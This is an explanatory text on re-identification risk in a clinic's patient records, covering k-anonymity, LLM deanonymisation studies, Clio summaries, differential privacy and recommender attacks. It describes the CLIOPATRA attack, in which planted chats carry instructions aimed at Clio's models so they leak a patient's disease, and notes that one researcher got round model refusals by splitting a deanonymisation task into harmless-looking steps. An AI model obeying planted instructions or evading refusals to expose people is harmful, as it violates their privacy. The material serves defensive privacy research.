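Even if only one woman matches the record, a stranger may not be able to find her, because the stranger has no list of the town's kidney patients. Only the details other than her illness can help in the search. About 4.2 other women also fit those details, and a random pick among all the matches would be right about 23% of the time.

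Ana's shift manager can identify her much more easily if he knows that she joined the programme, because he has to distinguish her only from the other 200 participants, not from the whole town. At the town's rates, the expected number of women bakers in her age band among those 200 is 0.014, so he can almost certainly find her row and read her diagnosis.

### k-anonymity

Latanya Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati developed a common safeguard for tables, k-anonymity, in the late 1990s. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it occurs in at least k rows:

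|{s : q(s) = q(r)}| ≥ k for every row r

Here q(r) stands for the quasi-identifiers in row r, and the left side is the number of rows that share them. The letter k now means the size of the smallest group, not the number of clusters or neighbours. A manager who knows only Ana's quasi-identifiers has at most a 1 in k chance of picking her row.

To reach a given k, the clinic makes the details coarser or leaves them out. For the six patients in the earlier example:

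| Quasi-identifiers in the table | Groups | k |
|---|---|---|
| Exact age and job | Six patients, each alone | 1 |
| Under 45 or not, and night work | Ana alone, Ben alone, Carla with Elif, David with Farid | 1 |
| Night work only | Ana with Ben, and the other four | 2 |
| Under 45 or not | Ana, Carla and Elif, and the other three | 3 |

The clinic can keep either the age band or night work in the records, but if it keeps both, Ana and Ben will each be the only patient with their combination of details. Larger programmes can keep more details before this happens, although each added detail splits patients into smaller groups.

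k-anonymity prevents someone from picking out a row, but it does not always prevent them from learning what is in it. If Ben also had kidney disease, the manager would learn Ana's diagnosis without knowing which of the two rows was hers. With Ben's actual diagnosis, the manager only has to notice that Ben checks his blood sugar at work. The other night worker's row must then be Ana's.

The method also requires the clinic to decide which columns an outsider might know. That is feasible for a table with six columns, but almost any remark in a transcript could help identify the patient. Making every remark match at least one other patient's would leave very little text.

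### From tables to conversations

The older research studied data in tables. Sweeney calculated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to single out about 87% of people in the United States. A few years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a Netflix customer's film ratings could usually find that customer in a dataset the company had published without names. They confirmed the method by linking two users of the film site IMDb to their Netflix records. In 2019 Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic details would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. These percentages measure how distinctive people are, but not how often an outsider has the second source of data needed to identify them, which in the Netflix case was a public IMDb page.

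A transcript has no columns to match, so identifying someone from it used to require a person to read it and follow up each clue by hand. Language models can now do this cheaply. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed the direct identifiers and asked a language model with web search to identify the person. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and cost $1 to $4 per user.

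They also tried matching forum accounts to a large set of LinkedIn profiles. When they tuned the methods so that 99% of the proposed matches were right, an older technique found 0.1% of the true matches and their language-model method found 45.1%. On a harder task, linking the same person's accounts in different film discussions on Reddit, the language-model method found only 2.8%. Success therefore depended heavily on how much each text revealed about the writer's life.

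Lermen and colleagues warn that their subjects were easier to identify than most people, since someone who links a forum account to a CV is not trying to hide. But they expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to other people. If it does, a list of names for the clinic's patients could be mostly wrong. For example, if the model wrongly named 7 in every 100 patients, as it did with Hacker News users, and correctly named only 3, seven of every ten names on the list would be wrong. Anyone using the list would mistake those seven people for patients or attribute another patient's illness to them.

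In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its software had asked people, including 125 scientists, about using AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and used LLMs to link six of them to specific publications. Some were theses, which identify the speaker because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li got round the models' refusals by splitting the task into steps that looked harmless.

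Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that they had identified nine people. Neither study could check its identifications against a list of true names. Six identifications out of 24 is a quarter, but six out of all 125 scientists is about 5%. Scientists are also unusual because journals publish detailed accounts of what they do. The method might work on a patient whose transplant was reported in the local newspaper, but it is less likely to work on Ana, because nobody publishes an account of her week.

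When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A clinic could not advise patients to leave out those details at intake, because its coaches need them.

### What masking names achieves

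In the AgentDoxx experiment, Wen and Li solved the problem of missing names by basing 822 synthetic interviews on real people, and the best models identified about 48% of them. To test one defence, they then ran Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that masks names, places and similar terms, on 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified. At least one of 12 model set-ups still identified the speaker in 85.3% of these interviews.

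Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters. The models mostly relied on ordinary phrases, such as a description of a role together with a project and a period of years. The 85.3% is a share of the 506 interviews, out of 822, that at least one model had identified before masking. It counts an interview as identified if any of the 12 set-ups succeeded. Masking, the standard method of anonymising text, lowered the average set-up's success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, a modest improvement.

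Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average to 34.2%. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. In health records, made-up details pose the same danger described earlier for phone filters.

The risk varied widely with occupation. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are indexed online and together describe one person, while many actors share the same film credits. For people who can be found, keeping only the models' confident guesses raised the share of correct names from 18–45% to 89–97% in six of the set-ups, so an attacker could discard most of the wrong names without checking them.

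Software can also rewrite the revealing phrases. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an earlier attack had traced to one person or a small group. Models still identified 26 to 40 of the speakers after Presidio processed the transcripts, and 10 to 12 after an earlier language-model method did.

The paper's own method, AURA, works in stages:

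1. A model with web search looks for details that could lead to the speaker.
2. The software rewrites the transcript repeatedly until a model can no longer infer those details, and marks every passage that had to change.
3. It writes several replacements for the marked passages and leaves the rest of the text alone.
4. It scores each version for what it reveals and what it loses, and keeps the one that reveals least.

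The models then identified between zero and seven of the 53 speakers. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers listed as useful. In Ana's transcript, "night-shift baker" might become "works nights in food production", which would be detailed enough for a study of sleep. But the evaluation used interviews about work. In a health transcript, losing about a quarter of the useful information could be much more serious if the missing part included a potassium reading or the name of a drug.

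### Removing identifiers from clinical notes

Hospitals have long used software to remove names, dates and numbers from doctors' notes. Palacios and Rorris, with their colleagues, tested current tools, as did Burkin (2026) in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors for clinical* and Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) in *SHIELD*.

| Study | Notes | Share of identifiers found | Common misses |
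|---|---|---|---|
| Palacios and colleagues | 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas | 96.0% for the best language model overall, 75.9% for an older tool | Hospital abbreviations and building names |
| Burkin | Nursing notes and discharge summaries with substituted identifiers | 98.9% and 95.3% | Names with few clues around them |
| Rorris and colleagues | 500 synthetic Greek discharge notes, 100 of them about kidney patients | 96.6% | Hospital names and addresses |
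| Posada and colleagues | 1,381 notes from Stanford with substituted identifiers | On average across nine types of identifier, 90% for the best large models and 81% for a small local one | Places, of which no large model found more than 66% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because each team counted identifiers differently. The older tool in the Texas study also ran without the list of each patient's known details that it normally uses.

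A high rate per identifier can leave many notes with something in them. The Greek notes contained 15.9 identifiers each on average. If the software finds each one with a probability of 0.966 and its misses are independent, the share of notes with at least one left is:

1 − 0.966^15.9 ≈ 0.42

Rorris and colleagues also found that 42% of the notes still contained an identifier or part of one. Most of these were harmless to patients, such as part of the hospital's name in the letterhead. In 10.4% of the notes, something linked to the patient remained, usually a month and year or part of an address. No note contained a patient's full name, telephone number, date of birth or hospital number.

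Researchers score the tools against notes in which people have marked the identifiers by hand, and people miss some. In the Texas study, the language models removed 414 details that the annotators had not marked, which the researchers scored as mistakes. A specialist reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all were genuine identifiers. These 49 came from the ten notes with the most disagreement, so the share of genuine identifiers among the rest may be lower. Published scores can therefore understate a tool's accuracy. They can also overstate the share of identifiers it finds, since nobody counts those that both the tool and the annotators missed.

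Many of the missed identifiers required local knowledge to recognize. For example, "TCH" is hard to recognize as an identifier without knowing that it stands for Texas Children's Hospital. When Palacios and colleagues named four categories of local identifiers in the instructions, their best model found 48 of the 61 it had previously missed. The small model from the Stanford study found 79% of hospital names in Stanford's notes but only 39% in an older collection from elsewhere. A clinic would therefore have to test any tool on its own notes.

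An automatic second check may not help much. When Burkin let the language model review its own findings, it discarded about a quarter of the genuine identifiers. The separate checking program in the Greek system flagged only 2 of the 271 leftovers, although both were complete telephone numbers, which were among the most serious.

Removing more text also means deleting or changing words that don't identify anyone. In Burkin's most thorough set-up, only a little over half of the passages removed from the nursing notes were identifiers. The Greek system put fictional names in place of 2.8% of the clinical terms it should have left alone, mostly drugs and conditions named after people. A researcher reading Ana's notes might find an invented surname where a drug had been, with nothing to mark the change.

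Even a perfect score would not make Ana's intake conversation anonymous, because these studies tested tools only on names, dates, numbers and places. A tool could remove all of them and leave "I bake at night, I'm 43 and I boil my potatoes twice", which someone who knows Ana might recognise.

### How often anyone identifies an ordinary patient

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about ordinary patients, because the researchers chose people they had some chance of finding. Everyone in AgentDoxx had a public web page. Wen and Li say their rates are not an estimate for the population.

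Wen and Li also ran an attack on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews. On the first pass, the model gave a confident answer for 124, but for 60 of these it had only found the published dataset itself. They then repeated the attack and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 interviews, or 3.4% of the total. Scientists were easier to match than other workers.

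That is probably the best available indication of the risk to somebody like Ana, but the true risk could be higher or lower. The speakers were discussing AI at work, not their health. There were no true names to check against, so some of the 43 matches may be wrong, and the strict rule may have excluded correct ones. The attack also used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and models are improving quickly. On the 143 AgentDoxx interviews before masking, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42.0% with web search, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest setting. The EDPB advises organisations to reassess anonymised data periodically because of this kind of change.

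Even at the low figure of 3.4%, an outsider could name about seven of the clinic's 201 participants. That would be a problem under European law, because the European Data Protection Board treats a file as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it.

The evidence for properly de-identified tables is more reassuring. In 2011, Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 published re-identification attacks and found that only two had targeted data de-identified to a recognised standard. In the one that involved health data, the attackers correctly identified two people from about 15,000 patient records prepared under Safe Harbor. Those records were tables without free text, and the attack took place long before current language models, so the result supports sharing tables more than sharing transcripts.

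Patients are easier to identify in tables that keep more detail. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital records from Washington State, which omitted names and addresses but kept the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending doctor. Using news reports, the researchers matched 35 of 81 named patients (43%) to their records. That rate does not apply to patients in general, because all 81 had been in the news. But a colleague who remembers when and why Ana was in hospital knows about as much as a short news report would contain, and might be able to find her record in the same way.

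None of the experiments on conversations tested an attacker who already knows the person. They all used a stranger with a search engine, who will usually fail to find a night-shift baker, although her shift manager could identify her without searching.

The clinic could therefore send the university a table that leaves out jobs and towns and gives ages in broad bands, after checking that every combination of values covers at least, say, ten participants. It should keep treating the conversations as personal data, whatever software it has run them through. If the university's researchers need to read them, they could do so on the clinic's computers, where the clinic can control who sees the text and stop copies from leaving.

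## What patient clusters reveal about their members

Ana's clinic could keep its records and conversations private and publish only summaries of its clusters, such as each cluster's size, average blood sugar and favourite activities. This often protects everyone, because a summary describes a group and names nobody. But a summary can expose a member if the cluster's members are too alike, or if somebody can compare two versions of the summary.

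### When everyone in the group has the same illness

Suppose the software puts 12 of the 201 participants in one cluster, and all 12 have kidney disease. The clinic describes the cluster as "12 members, kidney disease, low-potassium diet" and invites its members to a cooking class. A colleague who sees Ana's invitation knows her diagnosis. K-anonymity has the same weakness, and a bigger cluster does not remove it, because the colleague would be just as certain if the cluster had 60 members who all had kidney disease.

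A cluster can reveal something about a member's health even if its members are not identical. If 30 of the 201 participants have kidney disease, a colleague who knows only that Ana joined the programme would put her chance of having it at about 15%. If he learns that she belongs to a cluster in which 9 of 12 members have it, his estimate rises to 75%.

A clinic that clusters patients on diagnosis or diet is likely to get groups whose members share a diagnosis or diet, so knowing which group a patient belongs to can disclose theirs. Before it publishes anything, the clinic should check what the members of each group have in common as well as how many there are.

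### When an average changes by one person

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Doctors usually diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above. Suppose a cluster has nine members with a mean HbA1c of 6.0. Ben joins as the tenth, and the clinic's web page now gives a mean of 6.3. Anyone who knows that Ben has just joined can work out his result:

x = nμₙ − (n − 1)μₙ₋₁ = 10 × 6.3 − 9 × 6.0 = 63 − 54 = 9.0

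Here n is the new number of members, μₙ is the new mean and μₙ₋₁ is the old one. Rounding the means offers little protection. If the clinic rounded both to one decimal place, Ben's result could be anywhere between about 8.05 and 9.95, but every value in that range means diabetes.

The same subtraction works when somebody leaves. When Ana withdrew from the pool, her cluster's centroid moved from (5, 2) with three members to (5, 2.5) with two. An outsider who saw both versions could calculate 3 × (5, 2) − 2 × (5, 2.5) = (5, 1), which gives her exact sleep and exercise values.

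Hiding small numbers can fail in a similar way. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company withholds the figure for high frustration, readers can work out that one conversation showed it.

The clinic can make subtraction harder by publishing on fixed dates, after several people have joined or left. If Ben and two others join in the same quarter, an outsider learns only their combined total. An outsider who already knows the other two results can still work out Ben's.

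### How Clio summarises conversations

Summaries of conversations are harder to check than averages, because a sentence can reveal something in many more ways than a number can. The best-documented system for producing them is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

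1. **Extraction.** A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. **Clustering.** Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and k-means groups similar answers.
3. **Minimum size.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
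4. **Summary.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Audit.** Another model scores each description from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). Anthropic treats 3 and above as acceptable.

Anthropic tested Clio's privacy protections on 5,000 conversations, with higher scores meaning less private information. About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the extracted answers. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. Clio's auditing model assigned the scores, and it had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. The test did not include an attacker, so it is good evidence only that Clio removes most private details when nobody is trying to extract them.

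Tamkin and colleagues did not give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to rich text. They also acknowledged that accurate summaries might reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it.

The protection also depends on how the company runs the system. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A clinic that bought a similar tool would need to know which version its staff were using.

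### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests an attack meant to extract a patient's illness from Clio. The attacker knows the target's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn a disease that the target mentioned to a chatbot. The attacker opens accounts and plants chats that resemble the target's and contain instructions aimed at Clio's models. If Clio groups the planted chats with the real one, the cluster reaches the minimum size even though it contains only one genuine patient. The model that writes the cluster's description may then include that patient's disease.

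The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio that they had built, not Anthropic's own service, and ran it with four families of language models. Their targets were 100 synthetic medical chats based on artificial patient records, which they mixed with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. For comparison, they asked a language model to guess each disease from only the age, sex and symptom, without Clio's output, and it was right 22% of the time.

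| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct, using a word search and guessing if necessary | Correct, using a language model and guessing if necessary | Answered without guessing | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, that the attack extracted information from up to 65% of medical chats, is lower than the 71% and 81% for Qwen because it excludes guesses. The confident version of the attack answers only when it finds a matching description that names a disease. With Qwen, it answered for 65 of the 100 chats and got 64 right. The ordinary version also guessed on the other 35 and got 7 of them right, for a total of 71. Using a language model instead of a word search to read the descriptions raised the total to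 81.

The same subtraction makes the Claude result look less alarming on average. Of the 34 diseases the word search found, 17 came from Clio's descriptions and 17 from guesses the attacker could have made anyway. But the first 17 matter a great deal, because the attacker knew they were right and guessing would have found only 4 of them.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Every synthetic chat stated the patient's age, sex, symptoms and medical history together, and the attacker had a list of the possible diseases. The Claude models were Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. The collection of chats was also small compared with a company's traffic.

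In a further test, the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one, and the attack succeeded much less often when there were more chats. With Claude models, the confident attack extracted the disease from 26% of the targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% (2 of the 100 targets) among 100,000. Both answers in the largest set were correct, while guessing was right about 53% of the time.

The automated audit flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the researchers had confidently extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score of 5. The reasons in its output were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age, sex and common illnesses were generic. Each detail is generic on its own, but the attacker had combined them.

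The attack also recovered random 24-character access keys, which nobody could guess, from 56 of 100 artificial programming chats. Each chat included an explicit request for its key to appear unchanged, which probably made the key easier to extract.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google could have related weaknesses, but they did not attack those systems. OpenAI's system sorts chats under fixed labels and publishes only totals that cover at least 100 users, so it produces no free text for an attacker to manipulate. An attacker might still plant enough chats to reach the 100-user minimum, then subtract them from the published total.

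If Ana's clinic ran a copy of Clio on its 201 intake conversations, the dataset would be the size at which the attack succeeds most often. With the experiments' minimum cluster size of 50, those conversations could form at most four clusters. However, enrolling dozens of fake patients at a clinic that checks medical records is much harder than opening a free chatbot account. Planted instructions would also have no effect at a clinic that clusters only numbers and writes its own descriptions.

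### Anthropic's assessment and the outside audit

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, design their own studies of Claude conversations. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and totals, and Anthropic's staff read every description first.

Anthropic also gave the results to a privacy team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to re-identify users and failed. The team linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from it. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy violation, since it exposed no person or small group. It still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

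In the audit, Imperial's team looked for people in results that Anthropic had already produced. Unlike the CLIOPATRA experiment, the audit planted no conversations beforehand, because Anthropic's threat model, the document that defines which attacks count, covers only outsiders who work from what the company publishes.

Anthropic considered attacks that use planted conversations and concluded that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were studying. The planted chats would then have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster and pass both automated and human review. The target's own chat would also have to be in the sample.

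Annamalai and colleagues answer some of these objections. They argue that an attacker can tolerate a low success rate because the confident version of the attack indicates when it has worked. They also built a variant whose descriptions mentioned age, sex or symptoms in at most about 15% of cases, and they think it would look harmless to a human reviewer. Their main argument is that privacy has to hold for each person, including unusual ones, so an average success rate of 2% does not make it acceptable that two patients' illnesses were revealed.

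Both sides agree that revealing an identifiable person's illness is a privacy harm. They disagree about how hard it would be to do in practice, and neither the audit nor the experiment settles that, because neither involved planted chats in Anthropic's live system. The obstacles Anthropic lists are real, and random sampling is probably the biggest. But its automated audit missed all 163 disclosures, so the company should not count the audit as one of those obstacles. Peter Kairouz, one of the three CLIOPATRA researchers, works at Google, which competes with Anthropic and has developed an alternative.

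### What differential privacy guarantees

That alternative uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation releases. The computation adds random noise to its results, and the limit holds whatever the attacker already knows. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be the computation. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

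Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails, and some methods set it to zero.

Suppose that without Ana's data, there is a 10% chance that the clinic's report will make her manager suspect illness on the night shift. With ε at 1 and δ at zero, adding her data can multiply that chance by at most e, or about 2.72, so it can rise to at most 27%. With ε at 0.04, it can rise to at most 10.4%.

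For an average, the clinic first sets limits on the values. If it counts any HbA1c below 4 as 4 and any above 14 as 14, replacing one patient with another can move the mean of n patients by at most 10/n. The clinic then adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose scale is:

b = (14 − 4) / (nε)

The scale is also the average size of the error, and 95% of errors are smaller than about three times the scale. With ε at 1:

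| Patients in the group | Scale of the noise | 95% of published means lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 of the true mean |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With this noise, the subtraction that exposed Ben no longer reveals his result. An outsider has to multiply the mean of ten patients by 10, which also multiplies the noise by 10. The error then has a scale of 10, as wide as the range from 4 to 14, and the mean of the other nine adds a second error of the same scale. With 1,000 patients, the noise has a scale of 0.01, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives a scale of 10 again. Ben therefore has the same protection in a large group as in a small one, but the large group's mean is accurate enough to use.

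The guarantee weakens with each new report. If the clinic publishes one every month with ε at 1, the values of ε add up to 12 over a year, and e^12 is about 163,000. The clinic has to set a total ε in advance and divide it among all the reports it plans to publish.

Differential privacy also would not prevent the disclosure through Ana's cooking class invitation. Her colleague learned from it that she belonged to the cluster, and he could still learn from a noisy count that nearly all its members have kidney disease. Differential privacy limits only what Ana's data add to a published result, so people can still draw conclusions about her from other patients' data. A group label can harm Nuno, who never joined, in the same way.

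### Private k-means and Urania

Ordinary k-means releases exact averages, so a private version has to add noise during clustering. In the simplest method, the software assigns each patient to the nearest centroid as usual, then adds noise to each cluster's patient count and to its total for each measure. It divides the noisy totals by the noisy count to get the new centroid, and repeats.

Suppose the clinic caps each patient's recorded sleep at 12 hours a night and exercise at 12 hours a week. Adding one patient can change the sleep and exercise totals by up to 24 hours combined. If the clinic has an ε of 1 for a single round and uses half of it for the totals, the noise on each total has a scale of 24/0.5 = 48 hours. Ana, Ben and Carla sleep a total of 15 hours, so the noise would obscure their centroid. In a cluster of 1,000 people who sleep a total of 5,000 hours, the same noise would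 typically shift the average by about three minutes. Running more rounds would require more noise in each one, because they have to share the same ε.

The software can publish the centroids but not the list of each patient's cluster, because the privacy guarantee does not cover that list. A coach who needs to know Ana's cluster therefore has to see exact, unprotected information about her.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, applied private clustering to conversations. Their system, from Google, works as follows:

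1. A language model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into numbers.
2. Private k-means produces the centroids, and the software assigns each conversation to the nearest one internally.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent.
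5. A model writes the description from those keywords alone.

In Clio, the model that writes cluster descriptions receives text derived from conversations, so an instruction planted in a conversation can reach it. Urania gives that model only words from a fixed list, so its privacy guarantee does not depend on a model obeying an instruction to leave out private details.

The descriptions become less specific as a result. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The unprotected system filed the conversation under Russian language support, and Urania filed it under AI applications and open-source technology. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chatbot conversations and measured how many of the unprotected system's topics it preserved. At their weakest privacy setting, with ε at 10 for clustering and 5 for keywords, the score was 0.723 and there were about 3,700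 clusters. At their strongest, with ε at 2 and 1, the score fell to 0.078 and there were about 300 clusters. A language model that compared the descriptions still chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, perhaps because broad descriptions read well, but a doctor could still find that a topic they need is missing.

The CLIOPATRA researchers also attacked a simplified version of Urania. With ε at 25, only 15% to 51% of the confident attack's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. With ε at 50, 58% to 100% were correct, depending on the model. Such large values of ε provide almost no formal privacy guarantee, since e^25 is about 72 billion. The noise still helped in practice because it sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust it.

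Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each patient. If Ana talks to the chatbot once a week for 12 weeks, the ε for all her conversations together is 12 times as large, which means weaker privacy. To limit this, a clinic would have to combine each patient's conversations into one record or cap the number it uses.

### What small patient groups lose

Statistics can stay accurate under strong privacy protection when groups are large enough. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study image requests in 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini. They published statistics on about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, and dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. Their clusters averaged about 2,500 conversations. If Ana's clinic used an ε of 0.04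 for a single count, the noise would have a scale of 25, which is 1% of a cluster of 2,500 but about twice the size of a cluster of 12 kidney patients.

Small groups can also be missing from the results. Urania can build its keyword list from the conversations. To protect privacy, it publishes a word only if the number of people who used it exceeds a threshold after random noise is added. With ε at 1, δ at one in 100,000 and one condition per patient, the threshold is 11. A condition shared by 20 patients would almost always appear in the list, one shared by 10 would appear about 10% of the time, and one shared by 3 would almost never appear.

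Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in *SHIP*. Their system finds common categories privately, then asks a language model to suggest others from general knowledge, so "kidney disease" could be on the list however few patients had it. It sorts the records into these categories and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. On WildChat, it was an average of 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method at answering questions with definite answers. But a better list of categories does not make a small count more accurate, and Ana's group would still have only 12 members.

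This affects care as well as research. Suppose the coaching programme suits most people but raises the average HbA1c of ten kidney patients from 6.3 to 6.8, a change doctors would generally want to know about. In a published report with ε at 1, noise with a scale of 1.0 would hide this change, while the same change among 1,000 other patients would be obvious. If the programme harmed only those ten patients, an outside reviewer could miss the harm and conclude that it was safe.

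Narrower limits would reduce the noise. If the clinic counted every value above 9 as 9, the noise scale for ten patients would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. But a rise in a patient's HbA1c from 9 to 12 would then not change the average, so the report would miss the patients who were deteriorating most. Merging the kidney patients with a larger group would also reduce the noise, but it would average their results with those of people who eat differently and take different drugs.

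The clinic's own doctors can avoid this trade-off because they already have access to the patients' records for treatment. They can monitor the ten kidney patients with exact figures and add noise only to reports that leave the clinic. To publish an average with a noise scale of 0.1, the clinic would need 100 kidney patients, so it might have to pool data with nine similar clinics. Ana's diagnosis would then be in one more database, unless the clinics could calculate the total without exchanging records.

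## What recommendations reveal about other patients

Ana's clinic can protect patients in a published report by adding noise or waiting until more people have joined. Its recommender is harder to protect because it bases newcomers' suggestions on records of what earlier patients did. Someone who already knows a little about one of those patients may be able to learn more from the suggestions.

### A plan copied from one patient

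Suppose Ana's clinic matches each newcomer with a single neighbour, copies that patient's activity and diet, and sends the result straight to the newcomer.

Rui works with Ana and joins the programme. He knows that she sleeps about five hours a night and exercises about an hour a week, so he gives those figures as his own. Ana is at distance zero from his invented profile, and the next nearest patient, Carla, is 1.4 away. The software sends him Ana's plan of short walks and low-potassium meals, and he can guess from it that she has kidney disease. This is attribute inference, because he has worked out an unknown fact about Ana from known facts and the software's output. His figures do not have to be exact. If he entered 5.4 hours of sleep and 1.3 hours of exercise, Ana would still be the nearest patient.

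Rui can't be certain that the plan is Ana's, because the software returns somebody's plan whether or not she has enrolled. But if he had entered the same figures before she enrolled, he would have received Carla's plan of swimming and a low-salt diet. If he saw the plan change in the week Ana enrolled, he would have little doubt that the new one was hers.

### Ten neighbours and fake patients

With ten neighbours, Ana's protection depends on how the software combines their plans. If it lists everything that any of the ten does, Rui still sees low-potassium meals but can't tell whose they are. If it keeps only items that at least three neighbours share, Ana's diet appears only if at least two others follow it. If it averages the neighbours' weekly walking time, Ana's 60 minutes carry only a tenth of the weight.

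Rui could defeat the average by registering ten fake patients with Ana's sleep and exercise figures but no walking. The ten nearest neighbours of each fake patient are then the other nine and Ana. The software reports an average of 6 minutes, and Rui calculates:

x = k × m − s = 10 × 6 − 0 = 60

Here k is the number of neighbours, m is the average the software reports and s is the total for the nine fake neighbours.

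*An Accuracy-Assured Privacy-Preserving Recommender System for Internet Commerce* (2015) describes this attack for product ratings. The attacker typically knows roughly eight of the target's ratings, copies them into k fake accounts and asks for recommendations. Any rating for an item the fake accounts have not rated must come from the target. *Differentially Private User-based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Based on K-means Clustering* (2018) gives an example in which a single fake user sees the recommendations change and learns which item the target has just rated.

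As with planted chats, this deception would be hard to carry out at a clinic that checks medical records, but not on a wellness app that accepts anyone with an email address.

### A coach between the software and the patient

In Fadhil's CoachAI, only the coach sees the suggestions, which would stop most of Rui's attempts. The coach would choose one activity for him, and he could not submit dozens of profiles to see how the answer changed. A coach who had read his record would also have no reason to give him a low-potassium diet.

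The coach can still disclose something by accident. Telling Rui "This worked for another baker on nights" would identify Ana. The software could show how many patients each suggestion comes from, so that the coach can take more care with an activity that only one person does. If the coach approves every suggestion without checking it, Ana has little more protection than if the software had sent the suggestion to Rui directly.

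### Early attacks on shops and media sites

*You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011), the best-known early research, describes an attack that needs no fake accounts. It uses the lists of related items that websites show to everyone. An attacker who knows some of the things a person has bought watches the lists attached to those items. If a new item rises on several of the lists at about the same time, the person has probably bought it. Any internet user could carry out the attack, and the researchers tested it with public data from Amazon, Last.fm, LibraryThing and the recommendation site Hunch.

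A clinic could create the same problem with a page headed "Patients who chose short walks also chose". One new member could easily change the list in a group of 201 patients, whereas one customer rarely changes the list for a popular product on a large shopping site.

Later work focused on membership inference, or working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's data were used to build it. Membership alone is sensitive in Ana's programme, because everyone in it has a long-term condition.

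*Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the attacker can see a person's past choices and the items recommended to them, but not the system's internal scores. The attacker builds an imitation of the recommender to learn how members and non-members differ. The main clue is the distance between the average of a person's past choices and the average of their recommendations, which tends to be smaller for members.

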